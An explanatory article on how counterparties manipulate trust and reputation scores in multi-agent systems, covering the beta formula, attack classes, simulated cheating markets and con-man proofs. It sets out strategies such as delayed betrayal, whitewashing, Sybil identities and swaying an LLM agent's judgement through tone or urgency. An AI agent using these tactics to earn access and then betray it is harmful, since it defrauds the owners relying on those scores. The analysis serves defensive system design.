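# How counterparties manipulate trust to gain access in multi-agent systems

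## How do agents decide whom to trust, and what can an adversary manipulate?

In a multi-agent system, separate programs called agents act for their owners. They request data from one another, buy services, run each other's code and hand over tasks. Agents with different owners need some way to decide what each of the others may do, and a common way is to keep a score of how the others have behaved. Researchers have designed and attacked such trust and reputation systems since about 2000, first for online auctions, file-sharing networks and electronic marketplaces, and more recently for AI agents that run on large language models. A counterparty (an agent with another owner or other interests) manipulates trust when it raises its standing by means other than being reliable, or when it is reliable only until it gains access.

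A service agent might maintain a product catalogue for a group of companies and receive corrections from suppliers' agents. It records whether each dealing had a good or bad outcome, and uses these records to compute a score between 0 and 1 for every counterparty. Counterparties with a score of at least 0.9 can write to the catalogue directly, while the others can only submit corrections for a person to check. This cutoff is an access threshold, the score at which a party receives a permission or becomes eligible as a partner. An attacker who reaches it can plant false prices in the catalogue without breaking into a computer.

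### Identity, trust, reputation and permission

Authentication establishes which party sent a message, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature. It doesn't show how that party will behave, since a dishonest party can also produce a valid signature. Trust is one agent's estimate that another will behave as expected in a given matter. Reputation is an estimate of an agent's conduct compiled from the reports of many others. Authorization is the decision to allow a party to perform a particular action. In the catalogue example, the signature check is authentication. The score is trust if it comes from the agent's own experience and reputation if it comes from the reports of others. The rule "0.9 or more may write" uses the score to decide authorization.

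Trust and reputation can conflict. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang treats "I trust you despite your bad reputation" as a normal thing to say, because the speaker may have private knowledge that outweighs the public record. He also separates reliability trust, the estimated probability that someone will perform, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on them in a particular situation. His example is an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, because the alternatives are worse, even though their estimate of the rope's strength is the same. A fixed threshold of 0.9 doesn't account for the situation, because it opens the catalogue at the same score whether a false entry would cost ten euros or ten million.

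Ordinary security vocabulary blurs these distinctions. In access control, "trusted user" simply means "authorized user" (Jøsang, 2009, tutorial slides). This usage is harmless when an administrator grants permissions by name, but when permissions depend on a trust score, anyone who can manipulate the score can change who is authorized.

Jøsang distinguishes hard security, which includes mechanisms such as authentication and access control, from soft security, the social control that a community exercises through ratings. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's network security agency, explains that hard security keeps attackers out but fails once they get past it, while a soft approach admits parties and lets them act until they misbehave. The catalogue uses a soft mechanism to control a hard one, so it may not detect a dishonest writer until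 a false price is already in the catalogue.

Trust is also limited in scope. ENISA gives the example of a seller with a good reputation for laptops and a poor one for cars. A supplier's agent that has sent eight accurate corrections has shown that it can send accurate corrections under review. This is some evidence of how it will behave with unreviewed write access, but weaker evidence than the score suggests.

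Besides write access, a counterparty may want to read private data, and lowering its score later does not undo the disclosure. It may want to call a tool that acts in the owner's name, such as a mail account or a booking system. It may want payment before delivery, or want another agent to install and run its code, which can give it access to everything else on that machine. Or it may only want to be chosen as a partner. Buyers usually choose the seller with the highest score rather than accept any seller above a fixed threshold. An attacker can then win by raising its own score or by lowering its rivals' scores, whereas lowering a rival's score would not help it pass a fixed threshold of 0.9.

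### The evidence behind a score

The service agent's direct experience, meaning its own dealings with a counterparty, normally carries the most weight because no third party had a chance to distort it. But there may be very little of it. In a large market, two agents seldom meet twice, and a buyer that relies only on its own experience is vulnerable to cheating until it has found some honest sellers. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) calls this period the initial window.

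Witness reports, in which other agents describe their dealings with the same counterparty, can fill the gap. But the service agent must then decide whether to trust the witnesses too. Jøsang distinguishes trusting someone to be a good car mechanic from trusting them to recommend one, and a person may deserve one kind of trust without the other. He also advises witnesses to report only first-hand experience, since otherwise several witnesses can repeat the same dealing and it can be counted more than once.

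Certified claims are statements that the counterparty itself supplies, such as a reference from an earlier client. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines such references with direct experience, witness reports and trust based on an agent's role. The model is designed for open systems, where agents with various owners enter and leave at any time, so any one kind of evidence may be missing. A signature on a reference proves who issued it but not that its content is true, and the counterparty chooses which references to show.

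### The beta formula

Many systems turn these records into a number with a formula from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. They treat each dealing like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Before the first toss, every possible bias between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the probabilities of the various biases follow what statisticians call a beta distribution, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The mean of that distribution is the score:

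score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A newcomer has no good or bad outcomes (*r* = 0 and *s* = 0) and so scores 0.5. With no bad outcomes, eight good ones give a score of 0.9 and eighteen give 0.95. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 0.8.

A newcomer therefore needs eight good dealings to gain write access to the catalogue. With *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, a score of at least 0.9 requires *r* ≥ 9*s* + 8, so every bad outcome takes nine good ones to offset. A counterparty with a long record can still cheat and keep its access. After eighteen good outcomes, for example, cheating once leaves it with a score of 19/21, about 0.905. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would require 98 good dealings from every newcomer, honest or dishonest.

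The service agent adds witness reports to its own record of dealings. Suppose it has had three good dealings with a supplier, for a score of 0.8, and a witness reports five more. With a total of eight, the agent gives the supplier access. Because most of the evidence can come from someone else, as it does here, Jøsang and Ismail also provide a way to discount reports from agents with low reputations.

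Jøsang gives a more general version in which the designer sets the starting score. When outcomes are either good or bad, the score is (*r* + *Ca*) / (*r* + *s* + *C*), where *a* is the base rate, or the score of an unknown party, and *C* is the weight given to that base rate. With *C* = 2 and *a* = 1/2, this becomes the formula above. With a base rate of 0.1 instead, newcomers would start at 0.1 and need sixteen good dealings to reach 0.9. Jøsang also suggests using the community's average score as the base rate. That would be a mistake for the catalogue if the community were well behaved, because with an average of 0.9 a stranger could write to it on arrival.

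The system can also give old outcomes less weight by multiplying the stored totals by a factor between 0 and 1 at the end of each period, before adding the new results. The score then reflects recent conduct more closely, but there is a limit to how high good conduct can raise it. At one good outcome per period and a factor of 0.9, the stored total levels off near 10 and the score near 0.92. With a factor of 0.8, the total levels off near 5 and the score near 0.86, so a supplier dealing at that pace would never reach the threshold, even if it were always honest.

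### What the attacker can change

An attacker can behave well until it has the permission it wants and then abuse it (delayed betrayal). It can also manipulate identities, either by dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one (whitewashing) or by posing as many parties at once (a Sybil attack). Trust models commonly assume that identities last, but *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) points out that this assumption fails in real applications, where an agent with a low reputation has good reason to start again. The attacker can also manipulate other parties' reports through false praise for itself or false complaints about others.

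The remaining target is the judgement of the agent deciding whom to trust. A language model may form an impression of a counterparty from its messages without computing a score, in which case the counterparty writes part of the evidence about itself. A friendly tone, a claim of urgency or a reminder of past help may influence this judgement, and nobody has set in advance how much weight each should get. Adding a score does not solve the problem if the model is free to make exceptions.

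These methods are easy to combine. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through just before completion because the buyer became suspicious, though nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

### Which part of the system each attack hits

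*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) provides the standard classification, which divides a reputation system into three parts. The formulation is the mathematical rule and its inputs, such as the beta formula and the ratings it uses. The calculation is the procedure that carries out the rule, on one central server or across many machines. The dissemination is how the results reach the agents that need them. The table matches the survey's five classes of attack to these parts, and its last column gives the consequence for the catalogue.

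| Attack | What the attacker does | Part it hits | Consequence at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Raises its own score falsely, for instance through mutual praise | Formulation, sometimes also calculation or dissemination | Eight good outcomes appear on the record without eight useful dealings |
| Whitewashing | Escapes a ruined score, often through a new identity | Formulation | The attacker is back at 0.5 and eight dealings from access |
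| Slander | Files false complaints about others | Formulation | Honest suppliers lose their write access |
| Orchestrated attack | Coordinates several colluders and several methods | Formulation, and also calculation and dissemination where colluders take part in them | One colluder can stay above 0.9 while others misbehave |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from computing or delivering scores | Calculation and dissemination | The attacker gets in if the service agent admits parties whose score it cannot obtain |

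Most of the entries concern the formulation, which Hoffman and colleagues regard as the upper limit on what a system can withstand. Choosing a formulation involves trade-offs. A system that counts only praise is immune to slander, but honest members then have no way to report a fraud. One that counts only complaints gives a newcomer the same standing as a member with years of good conduct, which encourages whitewashing. Sensitivity to complaints also involves a trade-off. Under the beta formula, a single bad report takes a supplier with eight good outcomes from 0.9 to 0.82, and the supplier then needs nine more good dealings to recover. This punishes real misconduct quickly, but it also lets an adversary do the same damage with one false report.

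Hoffman and colleagues use "whitewashing" broadly. They include "traitors", who build a good record before they attack, because a long record can hide recent abuse if old conduct counts as much as new. ENISA uses the word only for rejoining under a new identity. The narrower sense is more useful here because a ban on new identities would not stop a traitor, who can succeed under a single name.

Orchestrated attacks are the hardest to detect. In the technical-report version of the survey, Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which colluders split into two teams. One team cheats while the other behaves honestly, builds its own reputation and slows the fall of the cheating team's scores. When the cheating team's scores are too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. Two colluders may not interact during the period a defender examines, so a search for close-knit groups that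 praise one another can miss them. Hoffman and colleagues call a perfect defence against such attacks an open problem.

All five classes concern how the score is produced and delivered. Hoffman and colleagues leave the separate, later decision of what to do with the score to "higher-level systems or users". Both the threshold and a language model's judgement are part of that later decision. An agent can therefore grant access carelessly even when the reputation score is accurate.

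### An attacker who knows the rule and can wait

Hoffman and colleagues assume that every attacker is an insider with legitimate access who can participate like anyone else. Kerr and Cohen study only attacks made up of permitted actions, such as a well-chosen series of honest and dishonest sales, and exclude break-ins to the computer that runs the system. Stolen keys and tampered databases are also dangers, but they call for conventional security measures. The attacker who matters for trust itself is a participant who knows the scoring rule, can wait, and wants one particular permission.

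Designers would be prudent to assume that the attacker knows the trust rule. ENISA recommends that operators publish their scoring metrics, partly because users need to understand a score before they can rely on it. Secrecy would not protect much anyway. Kerr and Cohen's cheating agents succeeded without knowing which trust system they faced, or even its general type.

Software loses little by waiting. Eight honest dealings may take an afternoon, and they often earn back what they cost. An attacker that wants to write to the catalogue only once has no use for a good reputation afterwards. If each accurate correction costs it 5 euros to prepare, the eight needed to reach a score of 0.9 cost 40 euros, and a false price that brings in 10,000 euros makes the attack worthwhile. ENISA's general condition for a resilient system is that the punishment for cheating should exceed the possible gain,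 but a lower score is little punishment for a party that was about to leave.

### Why random cheats are a poor test

Kerr and Cohen observe that many proposals for trust systems rely on simulations in which agents behave consistently or cheat at random, regardless of what happened before. These agents are much easier to screen out than deliberate attackers, and the beta formula does very well against them. A seller that cheats at random in half of its dealings has a 1 in 256 chance of opening with eight good outcomes in a row, which would bring its score to 0.9. Later routes to 0.9, such as seventeen good outcomes and one bad, add almost nothing to that probability. The catalogue's rule would therefore keep out more than 99 per cent of these sellers, but it would admit any attacker that behaved well in its first eight dealings.

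The gap arises because the formula estimates a fixed tendency to behave well and assumes that the same tendency will govern the next dealing. That is true by construction for an agent that cheats at random. A strategic attacker chooses its conduct according to what is at stake, so its eight good outcomes accurately record only how it behaves when there is little to steal. More data of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty of the estimate without making it a better guide to how the attacker behaves when there is more to steal.

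Kerr and Cohen tested this in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest, 250 that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed a deliberate cheating strategy. Reporting conditions were ideal for the defence, because buyers always told the truth about sellers and could see all of each other's reports. The deliberate cheats still defeated several published trust systems. One tactic, which Kerr and Cohen called proliferation, was to post large numbers of offers to win an unfair share of the sales. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, a larger share than most real markets would contain. Kerr and Cohen acknowledge this objection but argue that successful cheating attracts more cheats, and that protection against cheating should not break down when cheating is common.

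Average accuracy also hides the problem when attackers are rare. Hoffman and colleagues measure a reputation system's success by how well its scores predict future dealings. Suppose that 999 of the catalogue's 1,000 counterparties are honest and the last is an attacker with a record of eight good outcomes. A rule that admits all of them is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it still lets the attacker enter false prices in the catalogue.

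## Can an agent earn trust honestly and then profit from betraying it?

An agent can profit from betraying honestly earned trust under most of the scoring rules that researchers have analysed. It deals honestly to build a good reputation, then uses that reputation to cheat. This tactic, delayed betrayal, is also called an on-off attack or a con-man attack. It requires no forged ratings or second identity. Searching for false reports will not detect it, because every entry in the record is true.

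### How many betrayals a record covers

A supplier that has honestly earned 18 good outcomes can enter one false price in the catalogue and still have a score of 0.905, which is enough for write access. A second false price lowers the score to 19/22, or 0.864, and the supplier loses access.

The supplier can then submit corrections under review like any newcomer. Eight good ones bring its score to 27/30, exactly 0.9, and it can write to the catalogue again. A third betrayal lowers the score to 27/31, and from then on the supplier needs the full nine good dealings to regain access after each betrayal.

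A supplier with a longer good record can cheat more times before it loses access. With 98 good outcomes, it can cheat eleven times. Kerr and Cohen use the term "surplus trust" for credit that a seller does not need for its ordinary business and can therefore use up without consequence.

Whether the cycle pays depends on what the supplier earns in the meantime. Let *h* be its profit from a dealing with write access, *u* its profit from a dealing under review, and *B* its gain from a betrayal. Over ten dealings, an honest supplier earns 10*h*, while one that betrays once and then works its way back earns *B* + 9*u*. Betrayal is the better business if

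*B* > 10*h* − 9*u*

If reviewed dealings earn as much as unreviewed ones, losing access costs the agent nothing, so it profits from any betrayal worth more than one honest dealing. If reviewed dealings earn nothing, the betrayal must be worth more than ten honest dealings. An attacker with no real business in the catalogue has *h* = 0, and its honest dealings only cost it money. At 5 euros per correction, it profits from any betrayal worth more than the 45 euros that nine corrections cost. The calculation leaves out refunds, contracts and courts, which may deter a supplier that the catalogue's owner can find and sue.

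### Delay, size, first meetings and departure

This arithmetic assumes that the service agent learns of each betrayal before the next dealing. In practice it learns later, a delay Kerr and Cohen call reputation lag. For example, a buyer discovers that a seller has cheated only when the goods don't arrive. If the catalogue's owners check prices every two weeks and a supplier's agent writes twenty entries a day, the agent can enter 280 false prices while its score is still 0.95. It would then need about 2,500 good dealings to restore its score, but it may already have what it wanted.

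Value imbalance lets an attacker earn trust by being honest in small deals and cheat in large ones, because the beta formula gives a deal worth 5 euros the same weight as one worth 10,000.

During the initial window, an attacker doesn't have to earn trust before cheating. It can cheat each buyer at the first meeting and move on to the next, and in a large market it may never run out of buyers. The catalogue's rule closes this window for write access, because a newcomer starts at 0.5, but the window stays open wherever a buyer knows no one in the market and has to deal with a stranger.

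Exit, or leaving the market for good, removes the penalty for cheating altogether. Suppose cheating led to permanent exclusion. A supplier that expected to make 1,000 more dealings at a profit of 20 euros each would lose 20,000 euros in future profit by cheating. With ten dealings left, it would lose 200 euros, and with none left, it would lose nothing. Kerr and Cohen consider this problem extremely difficult and find it in most trust systems.

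### Cheats in a simulated market

Kerr and Cohen tested these weaknesses in their simulated market, which offered 1,000 products, most of them cheap. All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and an honest seller kept a quarter of that price as profit. A cheat took the money and shipped nothing, so it kept the whole price, four times the honest profit. Each buyer needed up to five products a day, chose the seller with the highest score for each, and found out after 14 days whether the seller had cheated. Every 100 days, newcomers replaced some of the buyers and honest sellers, while the dishonest sellers stayed. Each run lasted 1,000 days, and the results cover the second half, when sales had settled.

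The experiment compared five trust systems. In Tran and Cohen's model, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. The beta system combines all the buyers' reports using Jøsang and Ismail's formula. TRAVOS also uses the beta distribution, but a buyer asks others only if it has too little experience of its own, and it discounts witnesses whose earlier reports were inaccurate. In Yu and Singh's model, buyers also ask others only when needed, and they treat having no evidence about a seller differently from having evidence both for and against it.

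Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, works more like a deposit. The market operator keeps an account of trust units for each seller. Each sale ties up a number of units that depends on its price, and the same units cannot secure two sales at once. A seller with too few units cannot sell. An honest seller's balance grows when the sale is complete, while a seller who cheats loses the units.

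The cheats followed these strategies:

- *Reputation lag:* deal honestly for 45 days, cheat for 15, then abandon the account and open another.
- *Value imbalance:* deal honestly on small sales and cheat on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales.
- *Re-entry:* cheat from the start and switch to a new account after a while.
- *Proliferation:* offer the same goods through many accounts at once, without necessarily cheating anybody.
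- *Combined:* run every strategy except proliferation in parallel, each through its own account.

The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. Above 100, dishonesty was the better business.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Proliferation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 | 332 | 6,765 |
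| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 | 521 | 578 |

Value imbalance is the cleanest test of delayed betrayal because the seller keeps the same identity throughout. Under the beta system, sellers using it sold 20 per cent less than honest sellers but earned 26 per cent more. Since a dishonest sale brings in four times the profit of an honest one, about a fifth of their turnover must have come from cheating. They still found customers, even though all the buyers reported the cheating truthfully.

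TRAVOS did worse than the beta system here, although both use the same mathematics. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to TRAVOS buyers ignoring others once they have enough experience of a seller, so each regular customer has to find out for itself when the seller starts to cheat. TRAVOS's precautions against lying witnesses also slowed buyers down, even though no witness in this market lied.

The lag strategy failed against the beta system, with a profit of 59 per cent. By the time the cheats came back under new names, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers. Because the cheats combined lag with re-entry, this result doesn't show how well a cheat would do by exploiting the lag under a single name. In Tran and Cohen's model, even random cheats earned more than honest sellers. Traders came and went, and buyers could learn only from their own purchases, so they were often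 back in the initial window.

The percentages come from one example run per system, though Kerr and Cohen say that results hardly varied between runs. They guessed the cheats' settings and did not tune them, so a better attacker might have earned more. They also point out that although a successful attack proves a weakness, a system that withstands one isn't necessarily safe. But sellers had unlimited stock, so a cheat could take far more orders before the complaints arrived than most real sellers could. Buyers also always picked the seller with the highest score, so the percentages don't apply to a system with a fixed threshold, such as the catalogue's.

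### Why the cycle can go on indefinitely

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, used proofs instead of guessed settings. Their attacker deals honestly until its trust score reaches a threshold *T*, betrays once, and starts again. For each trust model, they calculated how many honest dealings the attacker needs to get back to *T* after each betrayal. If that number has a fixed upper limit, the attacker can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

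The proof for the beta formula is short. Suppose the score is exactly *T* after *t* dealings. The number of good outcomes plus one then equals *T*(*t* + 2). A betrayal adds one to the total and nothing to the good outcomes, and *n* honest dealings add *n* to both. The score is back at *T* when

(*T*(*t* + 2) + *n*) / (*t* + 3 + *n*) = *T*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *T* / (1 − *T*)

The number of honest dealings needed to offset a betrayal does not depend on the length of the record, *t*. Whether the betrayal comes after ten dealings or ten thousand, it takes four honest dealings to offset at a threshold of 0.8, nine at 0.9 and nineteen at 0.95.

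Yu and Singh's model has the same weakness, though it uses a different rule. Its scores run from −1 to 1. At high scores, each good dealing closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the score and 1, and each betrayal widens the gap by a fixed factor. If a good dealing multiplies the gap by 0.9 and a betrayal divides it by 0.8, three good dealings raise the score above where it was before the betrayal. With a smaller reward and a heavier penalty (0.975 and 0.65), it takes eighteen. Lower scores follow other formulas, but Salehi-Abari and White show that they require the same number of good dealings.

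Regret, a model that gives recent outcomes more weight, also uses a scale from −1 to 1. Under Regret, the attacker needs fewer than (1 + *T*) / (1 − *T*) honest dealings. For a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is again nine. In FIRE, old outcomes fade exponentially, and the number of honest dealings needed depends on how fast they fade, but it too stays constant from cycle to cycle.

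The attacker only has to know the score it wants to plan its cycle against Regret or the beta formula. It must also know the settings to plan one against FIRE or Yu and Singh's model. This difference matters less if the attacker can see when it has gained access, because it can then stay honest until that happens, without using any formula.

The theorems cover only the part of each model that scores direct experience. They also assume that every outcome is either good or bad, that the victim notices a betrayal immediately, and that the attacker's score is exactly at the threshold when it betrays. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010), which gives the full proofs, says in a footnote that this last simplification needs more investigation. For the beta formula, the simplification favours the defence, because an attacker that starts above the threshold needs fewer dealings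 to get back to it after a betrayal, like the supplier that needed only eight. Salehi-Abari and White also ran simulations, but these used one attacker and one victim following the same rules, so they illustrate the formulas and add little independent evidence.

The proofs also do not show that an attacker gains more than trustworthy agents do. In them, a model counts as vulnerable if a malicious agent can make itself look trustworthy. In *DART*, another report from 2010, Salehi-Abari and White tighten the definition to require this larger gain as well. At a threshold of 0.9, the attacker achieves it only if the betrayal is worth more than 10*h* − 9*u*.

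### Forgetting old conduct

A natural remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old outcomes, so that no agent can rely indefinitely on past good behavior. If the service agent multiplies the weight of past outcomes by 0.9 at each dealing, the score can never exceed 11/12, about 0.917, and a newcomer needs sixteen good dealings to reach 0.9, twice as many as before.

A long clean record now gives a supplier almost no protection. One betrayal lowers its score to 10/12, or 0.833, and it loses access immediately. After *n* further good dealings its score is (11 − 0.9ⁿ)/12, which reaches the 0.9 threshold when *n* is 16. If it repeats the cycle, it needs 17 good dealings, because the previous betrayal still lowers its score slightly. An attacker that spends 5 euros on each honest dealing therefore pays 85 euros per betrayal instead of 45. That is enough to protect a catalogue in which a false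 price is worth 60 euros to the attacker, but not one in which it is worth 10,000.

Forgetting can also reduce the number of honest dealings an attacker needs to recover from a betrayal. FIRE's score for direct experience is a weighted average of past outcomes only. By Salehi-Abari and White's formula, an attacker facing the same factor of 0.9 returns to the equivalent threshold after seven honest dealings, compared with nine if nothing faded. In their calculations for four speeds of forgetting, the fastest required 4.4 honest dealings per betrayal and the slowest 7.8. The beta formula also includes one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one, which give a newcomer its 0.5. These never fade, so a supplier has to keep outweighing them with recent good conduct, whereas in FIRE nothing else holds the score down as the betrayal fades.

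The protection also shuts out honest suppliers that make occasional mistakes. Under the plain beta formula, a supplier that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its dealings ends up with a score near 0.95 and generally keeps its access. With forgetting, it has access only when its last sixteen dealings were all good, which is true at most 44 per cent of the time. Even a supplier with an error rate of 1 per cent would lack access about 15 per cent of the time.

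### Heavier penalties and honest mistakes

The service agent could instead count each betrayal as several bad outcomes. If each one counts as five, a supplier needs 45 honest dealings to offset a betrayal at a threshold of 0.9, up from nine. But the service agent usually sees only that a price was wrong, so an honest supplier that mistypes a figure gets the same penalty. To keep its access in the long run, that supplier can make mistakes in no more than 2.2 per cent of its dealings, compared with 10 per cent under the plain formula.

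This trade-off affects any rule that only counts good and bad outcomes. If the rule tolerates a certain rate of honest error, an attacker can cheat at that rate and keep its access. Heavier penalties work well where honest agents almost never fail, but they work badly where deliveries go missing or data arrive late through nobody's fault.

Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, uses Yu and Singh's rule, but every betrayal permanently lowers the reward for later good dealings and raises the penalty for later betrayals. In one of their settings, with an initial reward of 0.1, an initial penalty of 0.2 and an adjustment rate of 0.1, an agent needs about 4, 8, 15, 30 and 66 good dealings to regain the trust lost in each of its first five betrayals. They prove that this number rises with every betrayal, so an agent that betrays after a fixed number of good dealings eventually fails to regain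 the trust it loses.

The paper describes AER as resistant to exploitation, but the number of honest dealings needed to regain trust is finite in every cycle. A patient attacker can always return, and if the fifth betrayal is valuable enough, it may be worth 66 honest dealings. The paper also calls the model forgiving because trust can always be regained. That description is generous, since AER has no way to restore the lost rewards. An honest agent that errs in one dealing out of fifty would, after its fifth mistake, need more good dealings to recover than it usually manages between mistakes. Over a long enough career, any constant error rate would keep it below the trust threshold most of the time.

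### Weighting by what is at stake

The service agent can counter value imbalance by weighting each outcome by its value in euros instead of counting all dealings equally. An attacker that cheats on an entry worth 10,000 euros must then complete honest dealings worth about 90,000 euros to get its score back to 0.9. A supplier that is honest in small matters and dishonest in large ones would soon have a poor score.

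However, the penalty still comes after the damage, and the choice of unit can create a new weakness. If one euro counts as one good outcome, a newcomer reaches a score of 0.917 with two corrections worth 5 euros each. If a thousand euros count as one outcome, it needs 8,000 euros' worth of good dealings first.

Basic Trunits limits the size of a sale according to the seller's balance, so a seller cannot use a few cheap sales to qualify for a very expensive one. In Kerr and Cohen's market, it was the only system under which value imbalance did not pay, with cheats earning 35 per cent of an honest seller's profit. It did poorly against re-entry because every new account started with free units. A later version, Commodity Trunits, also limits how fast a seller can trade. Such explains that this reduces what a cheat can take during the reputation lag.

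These limits also restrict honest sellers. A capable newcomer has to turn down large orders, a busy seller has to wait, and one failed delivery of an expensive item can wipe out the credit from many cheap ones. The system also needs a measure of what is at stake, and permission to read a customer file has no price, as a sale does. *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes PeerTrust, a scheme for file-sharing networks that uses a context factor to separate critical transactions from less critical ones. Somebody has to decide in advance which transactions are critical, and an attacker will look for one that they misjudged.

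### Penalising a sudden decline

TrustGuard takes a different approach to agents that alternate between good and bad conduct. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, set out to make an attacker do as much honest work as possible for each misuse of its reputation. Their score combines the current period's average rating *R*, the average of earlier periods *H*, and the change between them:

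score = *aR* + *bH* + *c*(*R* − *H*)

The weight *c* is small when conduct improves and large when it gets worse. An agent therefore loses trust quickly and regains it more slowly.

As an illustration, suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and *c* is 0.1 for an improvement and 1 for a decline. A supplier with a perfect history cheats in a fifth of its dealings during one period, so *R* is 0.8 and *H* is 1. Without the last term, its score would be 0.9 and it would keep its access. The last term lowers the score to 0.7.

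How long the supplier stays out depends on how the service agent averages past ratings. Suppose the agent keeps ratings for ten periods, and the supplier cheated so heavily in one of them that its rating for that period was 0.1. A plain average of the ten is 0.91, and after one clean period the score is back at 0.96. Srivatsa and colleagues also offer a pessimistic average, which gives more weight to periods with worse ratings. That average is 0.53 and the score after a clean period is 0.81, so the supplier stays out until the bad period drops out of memory. A longer memory makes the wait longer, and Srivatsa and colleagues found a way to provide one with little storage. Their system keeps precise values for recent periods and averages older ones over increasingly long spans, so eight stored numbers can cover 255 periods.

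TrustGuard penalises a supplier with a small, steady error rate less than AER does. If 5 per cent of its dealings go wrong in every period, *R* and *H* are equal, so the last term is zero and the score stays at 0.95. But when a period has only five dealings, one chance mistake lowers *R* to 0.8 and, with *H* at 0.95, the score to about 0.73. A software fault that spoils a whole period looks the same as an attack, so under the pessimistic average the honest supplier would receive the full penalty.

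Srivatsa and colleagues report that, in their simulations, TrustGuard effectively countered oscillating attackers, which switch between good and bad conduct. They do not consider other strategies. An attacker that betrays once and never returns suffers no penalty under their rule, however large *c* is.

### How eBay sellers behave before they leave

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) assembled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers and found that those with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

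Sellers who exploit their reputation to cheat buyers before leaving would produce this pattern, but so would businesses that run into trouble, ship late or not at all, and close. Bad ratings may also drive sellers away. The ratings record that buyers complained more often, but not whether the seller could have delivered.

In the same data, a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5 per cent before its first negative rating and shrinking by 8 per cent afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and did much less harm to sales. So a seller has a strong reason to behave well while its record is spotless, and less reason once it has a negative rating. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu attribute the faster complaints to a fall in the seller's effort. If so, a penalty that depends on reputation would be weakest for the sellers most likely to cheat.

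Their earlier version also describes an easy way to build a record. On eBay, a member could collect favourable ratings as a buyer and then use them as a seller, and in the paper's model, better sellers have more to gain from doing this. Paying promptly for a few small purchases is weak evidence that someone will ship an expensive camera, but it raised the same score. Honest newcomers and cheats can both use the tactic, so a buyer can't tell from the rating total which of them is selling the camera.

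## What can an attacker gain from new or multiple identities?

Whitewashing under a new name gives an attacker a clean record, while a Sybil attack gives it the influence of many parties. Authentication doesn't prevent either attack because, in an example from Such, a buyer can verify that it is dealing with the account seller1 but can't tell that the same agent also runs seller2. Such treats both attacks as one problem, unlinkability, meaning that other agents cannot tell whether two names are related.

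### Why a fresh start is cheap

After a betrayal at a score of exactly 0.9, a supplier needs nine good dealings to regain write access under its old name but only eight under a new one. Each further betrayal adds nine to the number needed under the old name, while a new name still needs only eight. After entering 280 false prices, a supplier would need about 2,500 good dealings under its old name, which would cost it about 12,500 euros, compared with 40 euros for a new name.

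A penalty that works through a score can therefore be no greater than the burden of getting a new name. Under AER, a new name cancels the growing penalties for repeated betrayal. TrustGuard's long memory has the same gap because it holds nothing about a new name. In Kerr and Cohen's market, re-entering under a new name was profitable under all five systems.

The service agent can make switching to a new name less attractive by giving strangers a lower starting score. With the base rate of 0.1, newcomers need sixteen good dealings, so an attacker that has betrayed once would do better to keep its name and complete the nine it needs to regain trust. After two betrayals it would need eighteen, so a new name would again require fewer. The lower starting score would also require eight extra good dealings from every honest newcomer.

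### The dues that newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a community cannot avoid this burden on newcomers as long as names are free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a fraction *α* of the members leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

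If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. If members can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single act of cheating. This would deter cheaters in theory, but one accidental error or one malicious member would then end cooperation for everyone.

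What does survive occasional mistakes is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate, while established members cheat them some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that an established member cheats a newcomer. A member who cheats an equal gains 1. With probability 1 − *α* that member is still there in the next round, and under a new name it would expect to earn *q*(2 − *α*) less than under the old one. Cheating doesn't pay if

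(1 − *α*) × *q*(2 − *α*) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the members leave after each round, *q* has to be at least 0.58. The average member then earns 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) per round, about 0.95 instead of 1.

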